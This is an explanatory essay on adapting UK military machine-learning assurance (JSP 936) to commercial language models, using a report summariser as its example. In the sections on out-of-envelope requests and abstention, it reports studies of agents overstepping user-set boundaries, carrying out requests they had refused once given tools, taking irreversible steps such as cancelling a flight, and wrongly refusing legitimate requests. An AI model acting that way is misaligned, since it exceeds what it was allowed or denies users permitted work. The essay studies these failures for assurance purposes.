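# Military machine-learning assurance applied to general-purpose language models

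## What military assurance requires, and how a language model differs from a classifier

Military machine-learning assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system which learned its behaviour from data is fit for a stated military use. Armed forces have long sought the same confidence in other equipment, such as radios and flight computers, by running trials and having a senior person decide whether the results are good enough to put the equipment into service. Machine learning makes that decision harder because no engineer wrote the rules the software follows. Instead, a training procedure adjusted a very large set of numbers until the outputs on example data looked right. Defence ministries have adapted their older rules to such software, but mostly with narrow systems in mind. These have one task and a fixed form of output, as in an image classifier that sorts pictures into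 a short list of categories.

The same ministries are now adopting general-purpose language models, which are large models trained on broad text to answer free-form requests across many tasks. Commercial companies build them, mostly for civilian customers, and ministries usually buy access to an existing model. It is unclear whether rules shaped by image classifiers still yield usable evidence about these models.

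### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) is an introductory guide from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). It describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and arranging it in a logical argument so that a decision maker can see how much confidence a system deserves. A system with a good assurance case can still fail. Poor assurance can lead a force to field a system before it is safe, or to field it too late and lose the benefit.

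An assurance case consists of a set of claims, a body of evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a team claims that its vehicle detector finds nine in ten armoured vehicles in daylight images from a particular drone camera. The evidence is a trial on 2,000 fresh images, in which the detector found 93% of the vehicles. That figure describes only the trial images. In the argument, the team has to show that those images resemble what the camera will capture on operations, that the vehicles in them were marked correctly, that nobody tuned the detector on them, and that 2,000 is enough. A reviewer can accept the 93% figure and still reject the claim if the team fails to show any one of these things.

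Dstl also wants the case to contain negative evidence, which comes from trying to make the system misbehave. Dstl thinks a team that finds none probably hasn't looked hard enough. American practice is structured similarly. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, centres on explicit claims and groups under them everything from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity reports. It divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it.

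Most of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, which means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. Dstl uses "test" for a pass-or-fail check of a single function, and "evaluation" for an overall judgement that combines many tests with experimental use. Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements, and validation shows that it meets its users' needs. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the requirements set no limit on false alarms, a detector could meet a requirement to find 90% of vehicles and still be useless to an analyst because it raises forty false alarms an hour.

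Evidence can also come from how a supplier built the product. This includes good engineering processes, records showing that staff followed them and, to a limited degree, the supplier's track record. Dstl calls this process-based assurance and expects a case to combine it with product-based assurance, which comes from examining the finished item. A buyer who cannot see the process has to rely more on testing the product.

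How much assurance a system needs depends on its risk, which combines the likelihood and consequences of failure, and on its exposure, meaning how many copies are in use and for how long. A transatlantic airliner needs far more assurance than a handful of low-risk devices on a short deployment. Dstl considers it an open question how much assurance is proportionate to a given risk. It also notes that AI still lacks the agreed good practice on which older assurance relies, so teams must argue each case individually.

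Some risk always remains, and a person has to accept it. Engineers and testers supply the assurance case, and the risk owner, a named official or officer with authority over the system's use, decides whether it is good enough.

### JSP 936, the British directive

The main example of such rules is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which applies across defence, from weapons to back-office software. The public text, version 1.1, dates from November 2024. In Part 1, the directive itself, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice, which teams apply as far as possible. For instance, teams must define the operating context of an AI component and demonstrate its performance there, and they should supply evidence that their testing was sufficient.

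The compulsory rules are less strict than the word "must" suggests. In the cover note, MOD calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. It tells teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Part 1 contains no scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate.

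Where the directive is firm is on who decides. Teams must give each use of AI one of five risk ratings, based on the likelihood and the impact of harm:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide bodies such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other large organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

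This scheme rates each use of a model rather than the model itself, so the same commercial language model could have a minor rating in one office and a severe one in another. The level of approval required depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. If the control is a staff officer who checks the output, whoever calculates the residual risk is assuming that the officer catches the errors. If that assumption is wrong, someone too junior will have made the approval decision.

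Each defence organisation also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee governance and training. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officers' first year, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Others are responsible for system-level assurance, so the officers do not supply the missing technical judgement. Local project owners keep responsibility for most risks and escalate the larger ones. The report describes the ministry's overall implementation of responsible AI as being at "a formative stage".

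MOD accepts that some AI systems cannot meet every requirement. A tailoring clause lets a team depart from the directive if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The directive uses "assurance risk" to mean the risk in the assurance process itself, which arises when requirements are imprecise, when nobody can trace them through to the finished software, or when the system is too complex or its individual outputs too unpredictable. In some applications this risk is too great, and "in such cases AI must not be adopted". The directive gives no threshold for telling a tolerable shortfall from a disqualifying one. The outcome for a language model depends almost entirely on that judgement, because two teams with the same limited evidence could in good faith disagree about whether to apply the tailoring clause or the prohibition.

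JSP 936 builds on two technical standards, and teams show compliance with both where appropriate. Defence Standard 00-055 covers the safety of software and other programmable elements, and MOD calls it the primary standard for software. Machine learning is the only kind of AI it addresses, so language models are not excluded. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for the whole system, which matters because an AI component has effects only through a larger system. It is harder to decide whether a given use of a language model counts as safety-related, because 00-056 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable harm, and text causes harm only when someone acts on it.

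MOD committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. No revised Part 1 appears to be public. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, still treats the 2024 text as the governing directive. A review need not produce a new text, and a revision could exist that outsiders have not seen, since the original circulated inside the ministry for months before publication.

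The visible change has been in the supporting guidance. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry technical direction on AI, published a handbook for practitioners. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates for model cards, which are short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for system cards, which record the same information about the system around the model. The handbook presents assurance as a repeated cycle rather than a single check. Part 2 of JSP 936 is harder to judge. *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a discussion tool for MOD project teams, identifies it as the toolkit for assessing ethical risk and notes that it is not currently available to the public. Outsiders can therefore see the five ratings but not the full method for assigning them.

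Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of Part 1 in a June 2026 report. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they identified eight areas of practical difficulty, including whether evidence and argument are adequate, and concluded that the directive provides a foundation but still needs methods and guidance to make it work. These difficulties arise even when the system is not a language model.

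### Where language models fall under the directive

MOD considered language models when it wrote JSP 936. They appear in its chart of AI techniques, and its examples of software in scope include large language models in human-resources applications. Its examples of software out of scope include common office productivity tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". Copilot also relies on large language models, so the distinction between the two cases depends on how the software is used.

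Where the directive does not apply, users are still responsible for keeping information secure and checking the output. Staff get little central help with this. Citing a freedom-of-information reply, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry leaves individuals to verify AI-generated information.

A tool that summarises reports for a headquarters is hard to classify, but the better reading puts it in scope. MOD lists decision-support tools as in scope, and a summary that shapes what a commander knows about the enemy is much closer to decision support than to tidying up an email. The risk attached to such a summary is also hardly low. However, the tool looks like office software, and someone could do the same job with a general assistant already on the network. Somebody has to decide that the tool is in scope before any assurance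 starts, and an officer who pastes the night's reports into an approved assistant may never have considered the question.

The directive has no separate evidence rules for language models. Its most specific warning is that generative AI can produce "credibly incorrect outputs" that lead operators into poor decisions. An analyst can often see from the picture that a detector has marked a barn as a tank, but cannot tell from a fluent sentence alone that a language model has placed a battalion on the wrong side of a river.

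### A vehicle detector and a report summariser

Two systems illustrate the contrast. One is a detector that finds military vehicles in drone images and passes the detections to an analyst. The other is a commercial language model that reads the reports reaching a headquarters overnight and writes a one-page summary for the commander's morning briefing.

| | Vehicle detector | Report summariser |
|---|---|---|
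| Inputs | Images from a known type of camera | Text of any style and length, plus written instructions |
| Outputs | A box, a category from a short list, a confidence score | A page of prose, with many acceptable versions |
| Typical errors | A missed vehicle, a false alarm, a wrong category | An omission, an invented detail, a misplaced emphasis |
| Training data | Labelled images that the project chose for this task | Broad text that the supplier chose before the project existed |
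| Supplier | A contractor working to MOD's requirements | A company selling the same model to many customers |

The detector's inputs vary with weather, terrain, altitude and camouflage, but a team can name these conditions and collect images under each. No short list covers the ways the summariser's inputs vary. A report may contain slang, a mistyped grid reference, a contradiction of the previous report, or text that an adversary wrote. This makes it harder to state the model's operating envelope, the conditions under which it performs acceptably.

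The two systems differ even more in their outputs. A human marks the vehicles in the detector's test images once, and a computer can then score every later version against those marks with almost no further work. Summaries are harder to score because two competent staff officers will write different ones from the same reports, and both may be good. Some errors, such as a wrong number or an invented unit, are easy to define. But whether the model left out something important depends on what the commander needed at the time, so it cannot be labelled in advance.

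Dstl points out that labelled images, besides training a detector, partly express its requirements. They amount to an instruction to count pictures like these as armoured vehicles, so an assessor can look at them to see what the project asked of the detector. By contrast, the text used to train a commercial language model expresses none of the headquarters' requirements. The headquarters states those later, in a paragraph of instructions, and the assessor has to test how the model responds to them.

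Evidence is also harder to get from the supplier of a commercial model. A contractor building a detector can provide data, records and engineers' time under its contract. The maker of a commercial model finished most of the work before MOD became involved and may not wish to disclose it. Dstl describes a similar problem with mass-market computer chips. The buyer cannot get the design information, so assurance relies more on testing the chip from outside, and the results support confidence only in the particular combination of algorithm, data and hardware that the team tested. The same reasoning applies to a bought-in model, which the supplier may also replace.

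The detector is also hard to assure. Its requirements don't trace neatly to the software, and its individual errors are hard to predict. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) lists properties that make AI harder to assure than ordinary software, among them probabilistic behaviour, dependence on data and the impossibility of testing everything, and a detector has all of them. The paper's point about reliance on ready-made models may also apply, since many detectors start from a network that someone else trained. The methods now standard for detectors are already a compromise, and they are harder to apply to the summariser.

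The summariser is in one respect easier to assure than a detector. Anyone with the source reports can check its plain-language output line by line, whereas nobody can read the reasons behind a detector's confidence score. But a full check takes about as long as reading the reports, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

### Three possible answers

Assurance methods might transfer to language models. On this view, a language model is one more kind of machine learning, and the same steps work on it as on a detector but take more effort. The directive gives this view some support, because MOD ties ratings to uses, tolerates some wrong outputs where the overall outcome is acceptable, and lets a team argue that the AI carries no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. A model that only summarises one type of report for one headquarters is rather like a narrow system. Whether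 the view is right depends on whether restricting the task also restricts the model's behaviour.

The assurance steps might transfer in part. Each step would then still produce evidence, but for a smaller claim than it supports for the detector. For example, a trial of 500 summaries might show how one version of the model, under one set of instructions, handled one kind of report, without supporting conclusions about next month's version or a different theatre. Partial transfer is useful only if the smaller claim is enough for the decision the risk owner has to make.

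They might also fail, in the sense that a team could carry out every activity in the directive and fill in every template, and still have no sound argument from the results to the claim. The summariser might still perform better than any officer on the staff, but nobody would have the evidence to show it. The risk owner would then have to choose between the tailoring clause and the rule against adoption, unless safeguards elsewhere in the system were enough to support the claim.

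Whether an assurance method still works for language models may well depend on the step it covers. For example, a method for choosing test data could still work even if a method for tracing requirements did not.

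## Writing an operating envelope for a language model

A trial in clear weather at 500 metres is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in fog at 3,000 metres. A team therefore writes down an operating envelope, which sets a limit on each condition. JSP 936 calls this the operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving.

Car developers needed operating envelopes because they could not test a car in every situation it would meet. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers declare the conditions in which an automated feature should work, such as weather, road class and speed. They then work out what the feature must be able to do in those conditions and build test scenarios that sample the conditions. This lets them report how much of the declared domain they have covered,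 which nobody could do for driving in general.

A hypothetical driving feature steers a car in slow motorway traffic. The developer identifies the conditions that affect it and limits its use to motorways, speeds below 60 km/h and weather without snow. The developer tests the car both well inside these limits and near their edges, for example at 30, 58 and 62 km/h. The developer must also show that the car hands control back to the driver or stops safely when the motorway ends or snow starts to fall. This works because the car can measure most of the conditions as it drives, and because a slightly higher speed usually makes the task only slightly harder, so a few tests near the edge are informative about the region inside it.

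The same method suits military perception systems. A drone's instruments record its altitude and position, and engineers know that altitude matters because a vehicle fills fewer pixels when seen from higher up.

### What JSP 936 requires

In paragraph 177, MOD defines the approved ODD as the environment in which a team has demonstrated acceptable performance. The envelope therefore depends on test results, not the designer's intentions. If nobody has tested the detector above 1,500 metres, its approved envelope stops there, even when the manufacturer advertises a higher limit.

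Under paragraph 38, teams "should" identify the ODD of a digital system such as the summariser. Paragraphs 75 and 177 are stricter and apply to all AI. They require teams to define the operating context, communicate it to risk owners and operators, and constrain the system's behaviour by place, time or function. MOD concedes in paragraph 74 that AI can make errors inside its ODD and that nobody should expect it to be reliable outside it.

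Testing must cover the whole ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases (paragraph 170). Teams must also demonstrate that the system behaves safely on inputs from outside the ODD (paragraph 171). MOD accepts that nobody can list every such input, so teams need only define responses to those they could reasonably expect. In many defence applications, these include inputs that an adversary has arranged. MOD also tells teams to consider whether the system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (paragraph 209). A summariser that fails safe would produce nothing and send the watchkeeper, the officer on duty overnight, to the original reports. One that fails operational would summarise what it could and list the reports it left out.

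Paragraph 36 introduces the "military delta", the gap between the conditions a civil product was designed for and those of military use. A team that buys such a product must identify the gap and test how much performance drops under military conditions, paying particular attention to hostile action. This requirement covers only robotic and autonomous systems, such as a civil drone bought for reconnaissance. For other software, MOD only recommends consulting military standards on the delta, where they exist. This looks like an oversight, because a commercial language model is also a civil product moving into a hostile setting. A team assuring one would be wise to follow paragraph 36 anyway.

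### The two envelopes written out

The figures below are invented, but they are the kind of entries a project team would have to write. This is the detector's envelope:

| Condition | Bound | Check in service |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 300 to 1,500 metres above ground | Automatic, from the drone's instruments and a terrain map |
| Sensor | One named daylight camera at full resolution | Automatic, from the image file |
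| Weather | No rain or snow, visibility above 5 km | Mostly automatic, from weather data and image contrast |
| Terrain | Farmland and light woodland, no towns | Automatic from the map, but judgement for floods or recent damage |
| Target type | Six listed types of armoured vehicle, not camouflaged | Judgement, usually afterwards |

Before an analyst sees a detection, software can check, at least roughly, all five entries except target type. If the enemy brings a new vehicle or better netting, the detector may report nothing, and nobody learns that it was outside its envelope until another source finds the vehicles.

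The summariser's envelope looks similar on paper:

| Condition | Bound | Check in service |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A one-page summary of the night's reports, with no recommendations or forecasts | Partly automatic, by classifying requests |
| Document type | Situation reports from subordinate units, in the standard format | Automatic for the format, judgement for the content |
| Language | English | Mostly automatic, but unreliable for slang and mixed text |
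| User | Watchkeepers trained on the tool | Automatic, from the login and training record |
| Permitted consequence | Informs the morning briefing, and no order rests on it alone | Judgement |

The permitted consequence affects how much harm an error can cause more than any other entry in the envelope. Nothing inside the tool can measure it, because it concerns what people do with the page after it leaves the system. The detector's envelope should also have this entry, but it matters more for the summariser because text is easy to forward and reuse for another purpose.

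Testing at the edges is also harder. The team can fly the drone at 1,450 and 1,550 metres, but no scale measures how far a document is from being a situation report. The team has to invent borderline cases, such as a report with two paragraphs quoted from a local newspaper or one that ends by asking for a decision. These cases are useful, but passing them is weaker evidence that the model can handle ordinary reports than a successful flight at 1,550 metres is that the drone can fly at 1,000 metres. The next section covers how to sample inside the envelope.

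The developer of a commercial model may not have stated the conditions the model was designed for, so the military delta may have no clear starting point. A team can build its own baseline. For example, it could have the model summarise 200 civil incident logs and 200 reports from a military exercise, then have the same officers count important omissions in both sets. If omissions rose from 2% to 9%, the team would have an estimate of the drop discussed in paragraph 36. The estimate would not cover hostile action unless the team also asked for exercise reports written to mislead the model.

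### Whether a model can recognise a request outside its envelope

Safe behaviour outside the envelope would be much easier to demonstrate if the model itself declined whatever did not belong. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this by giving each model 21 jobs in turn, such as answering a bank's customers, with written instructions on what to answer and what to refuse. They sent it legitimate requests, plainly unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions reworded to look like part of the job. These are some of the results in English:

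| Model | Accepted legitimate requests | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Newer models have since replaced all five, so the absolute figures are dated. They still show that a model can do this well, and that two models with nearly identical scores on plain questions can score very differently on disguised ones. The two weakest models in the table are open-weight, which makes them attractive for classified work because an organisation can download them and run them on its own closed network.

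Instructions can help, but their effect is hard to predict. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each request to follow the original instructions, Llama-3.3's combined score for accepting and refusing correctly rose by 41 points. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 57% of legitimate requests, down from 97%. A team that changes the wording of its instructions has to test again for both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals.

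An exam question sent to a bank's assistant is far out of scope, however. A watchkeeper is much more likely to make a request just outside the scope, such as asking for the summary and then asking which of two units should move first. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a scope filter that needs no out-of-scope examples. It records which of a model's internal features tend to follow one another when the model processes in-scope examples, and flags requests that produce unusual sequences. Requests from a neighbouring topic were substantially harder to detect than requests from a distant one. On a set of 150 narrowly defined kinds of request, accuracy fell sharply for the smaller of the two models tested. The filter also needs access to the model's internal activations, which a customer buying access to a closed model will not normally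 have.

Some requests are partly inside the envelope. If a watchkeeper asks for a summary that ends with a recommended course of action, the model should write the summary and leave out the recommendation. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on requests of this kind, where two or more of an organisation's rules apply at once. The models mishandled 33% of them, ranging from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers also tested five of the models on one rule at a time and found error rates of only 2% to 4%. A team that tested each entry in the summariser's envelope separately could get excellent results and still field a tool that fails on ordinary mixed requests. The true error rates are probably higher, because the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that human reviewers found in a sample.

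### Requests the model cannot properly answer

A request can also fit every entry in the envelope even though the source material doesn't support an answer. For instance, two reports may give different locations for the same battalion. The summariser should then point out the conflict instead of picking a location, which researchers call abstention.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents, which are models connected to tools, hold back from tasks they shouldn't carry out. It used 263 pairs of tasks, where a single change makes one task in each pair wrong to carry out. In one example, an agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 policy document, but the official register lists the approved version as 2025. A model scores only if it completes the sound task and abstains from the flawed one, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. The best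 of 17 models got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents noticed the problem only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight. Newer models may do better, but the study found that abstention was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so a ministry can't assume that a more capable model will abstain more reliably.

Models seem to have more trouble with ambiguous objects than with missing ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that handle both images and text, using 6,069 images with instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object named in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. The summariser would face similar ambiguity if a report mentioned "the bridge" in a sector with two bridges. The percentages may not carry over from robot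 instructions to summaries, but if the summariser guessed which bridge was meant, a fluent summary would hide the guess from the commander.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers is not a dependable remedy. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models' internal states often indicate that a problem has no solution even though their answers don't. In the off-topic tests, turning reasoning on lowered the Qwen-3 models' average refusal rate for plain off-topic questions, although two of the seven models became much better at refusing both plain and disguised ones.

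If the headquarters later connects its summariser to tools, the earlier refusal tests will no longer be enough. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refused in conversation with what they did when they could call tools. In the worst cases, models went ahead with 66% of the requests they had previously refused. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents web tasks and a boundary set by the user, and estimated that they overstepped it in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Both results suggest that a team has to test behaviour at the edge of the envelope on the system as staff will use it.

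### A separate filter and its false alarms

A separate model can enforce the operating envelope. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a help desk for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. Before looking anything up, the system makes a separate call to a language model to classify each message as on-topic or off-topic. A headquarters could use the same method to check requests against the summariser's task entry, and could test the filter on its own with requests that officers had labelled.

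Any filter also stops some legitimate requests, and these can make up a large share of refusals when few requests are out of scope. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 lie outside the envelope, and its filter has the error rates that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed in the off-topic tests. The filter would stop nearly all of the 50 out-of-scope requests, but also about 5% of the 950 legitimate ones, or roughly another 50. About half of its refusals would therefore be wrong. Staff who regularly see this many wrong refusals will press for a looser filter or find another tool.

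### Bounding the use instead of the model

One objection is that the summariser has no real operating envelope, because nobody designed the general-purpose model behind it for one set of conditions, as a car developer designs a motorway feature. Shaheen and Mendelson note a technical version of this problem. Researchers used to define an out-of-scope input as one unlike the training data, but very broad training data blurs that line. If the objection is right, the table above describes only what the headquarters hopes for.

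The headquarters can still bound the use even if nobody can bound the model. Other regulated fields already do this. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform whose assistant should answer only questions about configuration and documentation. A user may still ask it for a diagnosis, so the framework makes refusing or redirecting such questions an explicit test target. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed military testing practice, likewise conclude that, if test methods mature, a team may be able to support a claim about one delimited role in command and control, though a broad claim about the whole system would fail. JSP 936 is compatible with this approach because an approved ODD depends on demonstrated performance, and a team can demonstrate performance within a use that the model's developer never considered.

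The reply is correct but incomplete. Unlike a car developer, the headquarters did not design the model it is testing, so it has less reason to think it has listed the right conditions. Altitude is in the detector's envelope because engineers know how it causes errors. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a language model leaves out one report and keeps another, so two nights could match on every listed condition and differ in an unlisted one, such as how many reports contradict each other.

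Richard and colleagues see two further obstacles to applying the driving method to command and control. The operational space is contested and much harder to specify in advance than weather, road classes and speeds. An adversary can also look for the edge of the envelope and push the system outside it.

Restricting a language model's task does not necessarily restrict its behaviour. A detector with six categories cannot produce a seventh, but a language model told only to summarise can still recommend, speculate or translate. The instruction makes this less likely but does not prevent it. The headquarters could restrict inputs more reliably by replacing the text box with a single button that sends the night's reports to the model with fixed instructions. The language, user and document-format entries would then be easy to enforce, and watchkeepers could request only summaries. However, the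 headquarters would lose much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive, and it would still have to check that the output was only a summary. Enforced limits of this kind are part of assuring the whole system, which is discussed later.

### How far users stray

No defence ministry appears to have published figures on how often its staff use a language model outside its approved purpose. The nearest civil evidence comes from the chatbot study that found errors on mixed requests. It examined 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, of which 47.6% touched more than one of the organisation's policies. Those cases were about three times as likely to go wrong. The study shows that people ask for what they need without thinking about the boundaries between rules, but the 47.6% figure does not measure how often they go outside an approved purpose, because many of the requests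 were probably legitimate.

Trained watchkeepers with a single job might use a language model outside its operating envelope less often than members of the public would. But they work under time pressure, and the model will attempt almost any task, unlike a detector, which an analyst cannot ask to do something else. An officer who has seen the model write a good summary has good reason to try it on a captured document or a draft order.

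A headquarters could measure some of this. MOD requires teams to monitor whether a system is still operating within its ODD, as often as suits the context, and written requests are easy to store and read. An officer could label 200 requests each month as inside or outside the envelope. If 12 were outside, the underlying rate would probably be between 3% and 10%, which is precise enough to show whether actual use still resembles the approved use.

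The request log would not show how the summary is used afterwards. Suppose the morning summary reaches a subordinate headquarters, where a planner uses it to choose a convoy route. That use is out of scope, even though every request to the model was in scope. MOD requires documents produced with the help of AI to say so. The headquarters that produces the summary could add its permitted use to that label and tell readers to check the original reports before issuing any order. If the planner ignores the label, the convoy's route will depend on a summary that the risk owner approved only for a briefing.

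## Choosing test data that covers the envelope

A team can test a system at only a tiny fraction of the points inside its operating envelope, so the results support a claim about the rest only if the team chose those points well. JSP 936 handles that choice mainly through rules about data.

### Four properties and three separate sets

Under paragraph 157, teams should show that their data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of assurance methods, sets out these properties. MOD cites the 2021 journal version.

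Relevant data matches the behaviour the team wants where the system will work. German road signs, for example, are irrelevant to a car for British roads. Complete data spans the inputs the system could meet, in realistic combinations. If every tank in the detector's images stood on grass and every lorry on tarmac, the detector might learn only to tell grass from tarmac. Balance concerns how many examples of each class the data set contains. MOD notes that a rare class may need more examples than its real-world frequency would give. Accurate data comes from the same kind of sensor as the fielded system and carries correct labels. Labelling can be hard even for people. Ashmore and colleagues, for example, ask whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

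Completeness is the hardest of these to show. Ashmore and colleagues separate the inputs a system should expect in operation, such as images taken with a fly on the camera lens, from those that arise when another component breaks, such as images from a cracked lens, and those an attacker designs. They list measuring completeness over the operational inputs as an open problem, and most of their examples are narrow systems.

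The four properties are recommendations, but paragraph 158 requires teams to keep three sets of data separate: training data, from which the model learns; test data, which developers use to decide when to stop training; and verification data, which a separate team uses to check the finished model. Otherwise a model that had memorised its examples would look as good as one that had learned the task. MOD also recommends collecting verification data separately where possible. Images from one afternoon's flying, for example, share the same light and mud, so splitting them into three sets leaves the sets too alike.

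The rule on separating data still applies to the headquarters, even though it did not train its summariser. Staff will adjust the written instructions until the summaries of some sample nights look right, and those nights then serve as training data. If an officer rewrites the instructions thirty times against the same 100 nights, a good score on those nights is weak evidence, so a separate team needs to hold back other nights that the officer never sees. The headquarters can do this as easily as a detector project can, but it has far less control over whether its verification reports are also in the supplier's training data.

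### From 720 combinations to 20

Suppose the team divides the detector's envelope as follows. The camera never changes, so it does not appear.

| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Equal bands from 300 to 1,500 metres | 5 |
| Terrain | Bare soil, grass, standing crops, light woodland | 4 |
| Light | Early morning, midday, afternoon, evening | 4 |
| Visibility | 5 to 10 km, 10 to 20 km, above 20 km | 3 |
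| Vehicle | The six listed types, in three size groups | 3 |

These values make 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 combinations. At 100 images each, the team would need 72,000 images. It can instead require that every pair of values occurs together at least once, such as the lowest altitude with woodland, or evening light with the poorest visibility. There are 143 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them. The team needs at least 20 tests, because altitude and terrain alone form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs and each test can cover only one of those. Twenty tests would take 2,000 images. Engineers call such a list of tests a covering array.

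The case for testing pairs comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US standards institute, summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two conditions triggered most failures. A program might fail only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Pairwise testing still misses some faults, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which it could find 50% to 97% of them. According to NIST, tests that covered every combination of four to six conditions found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. For the detector, covering every set of three values takes at least 80 tests and every set of four at least 240, so the reduction in the number of tests shrinks quickly.

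A neural network has no line of code that fails when two conditions meet, so these figures may not apply to it. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) nonetheless describes covering arrays as a good fit for detectors, because quirks in the training data may make a network sensitive to particular combinations of object properties. It presents them as a supplement to random sampling, which can catch faults that depend on more conditions. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) offers some evidence from training, citing an earlier finding that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that the choice of bands also matters, because testers must first divide continuous conditions such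 as altitude into discrete values and can miss a weakness confined to part of a band.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a data set. If the detector's images contain 130 of the 143 pairs, pairwise coverage is 91%. A companion measure gives the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. It is 0 when the training data includes every combination in the test data and 1 when it includes none. The detector team can calculate this from its own records and see which combinations are new to the detector, but a customer of a commercial language model can't, because the supplier holds the training data.

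### Whether similar inputs behave alike

The headquarters could draw up the same kind of table for its summariser, and the same arithmetic would apply. The conditions might be the number of reports, their length, the number of contradictions, the density of typing errors and the position of the most important report.

The number of possible inputs is not the obstacle either. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels can take so many forms that the number has about 158,000 digits, yet engineers test detectors with a few thousand images because they expect a detector to perform similarly on images in the same band. Ashmore and colleagues note that some formal checks on neural networks assume that similar inputs have similar outputs and that the output changes smoothly as the input changes. Richard and colleagues, writing about agents, say that established methods need a space bounded "well enough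 for a sample to stand for the whole". The smoothness assumption fails even for detectors when an attacker designs the input, but it is a reasonable approximation under ordinary changes in light or altitude.

The summariser's table is useful only if batches of reports in the same cell get equally good summaries. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that reword a prompt without changing its meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an early test in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, produced scores 45 points apart.

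Newer models do better but still react to trivial changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. For each kind of change, these are the average drops in accuracy, in points, under the most harmful variant:

| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters before or after the prompt | Paraphrase |
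|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to most models, perhaps because another language model wrote the paraphrases and tidied the questions. Typing errors hurt all of them, which matters for a headquarters whose reports come from tired people in vehicles. Step-by-step reasoning helped only modestly, cutting Claude's average drop on the most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4. These results are a limited guide to the summariser because choosing among four answers is unlike writing a page of prose, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the variation is chance.

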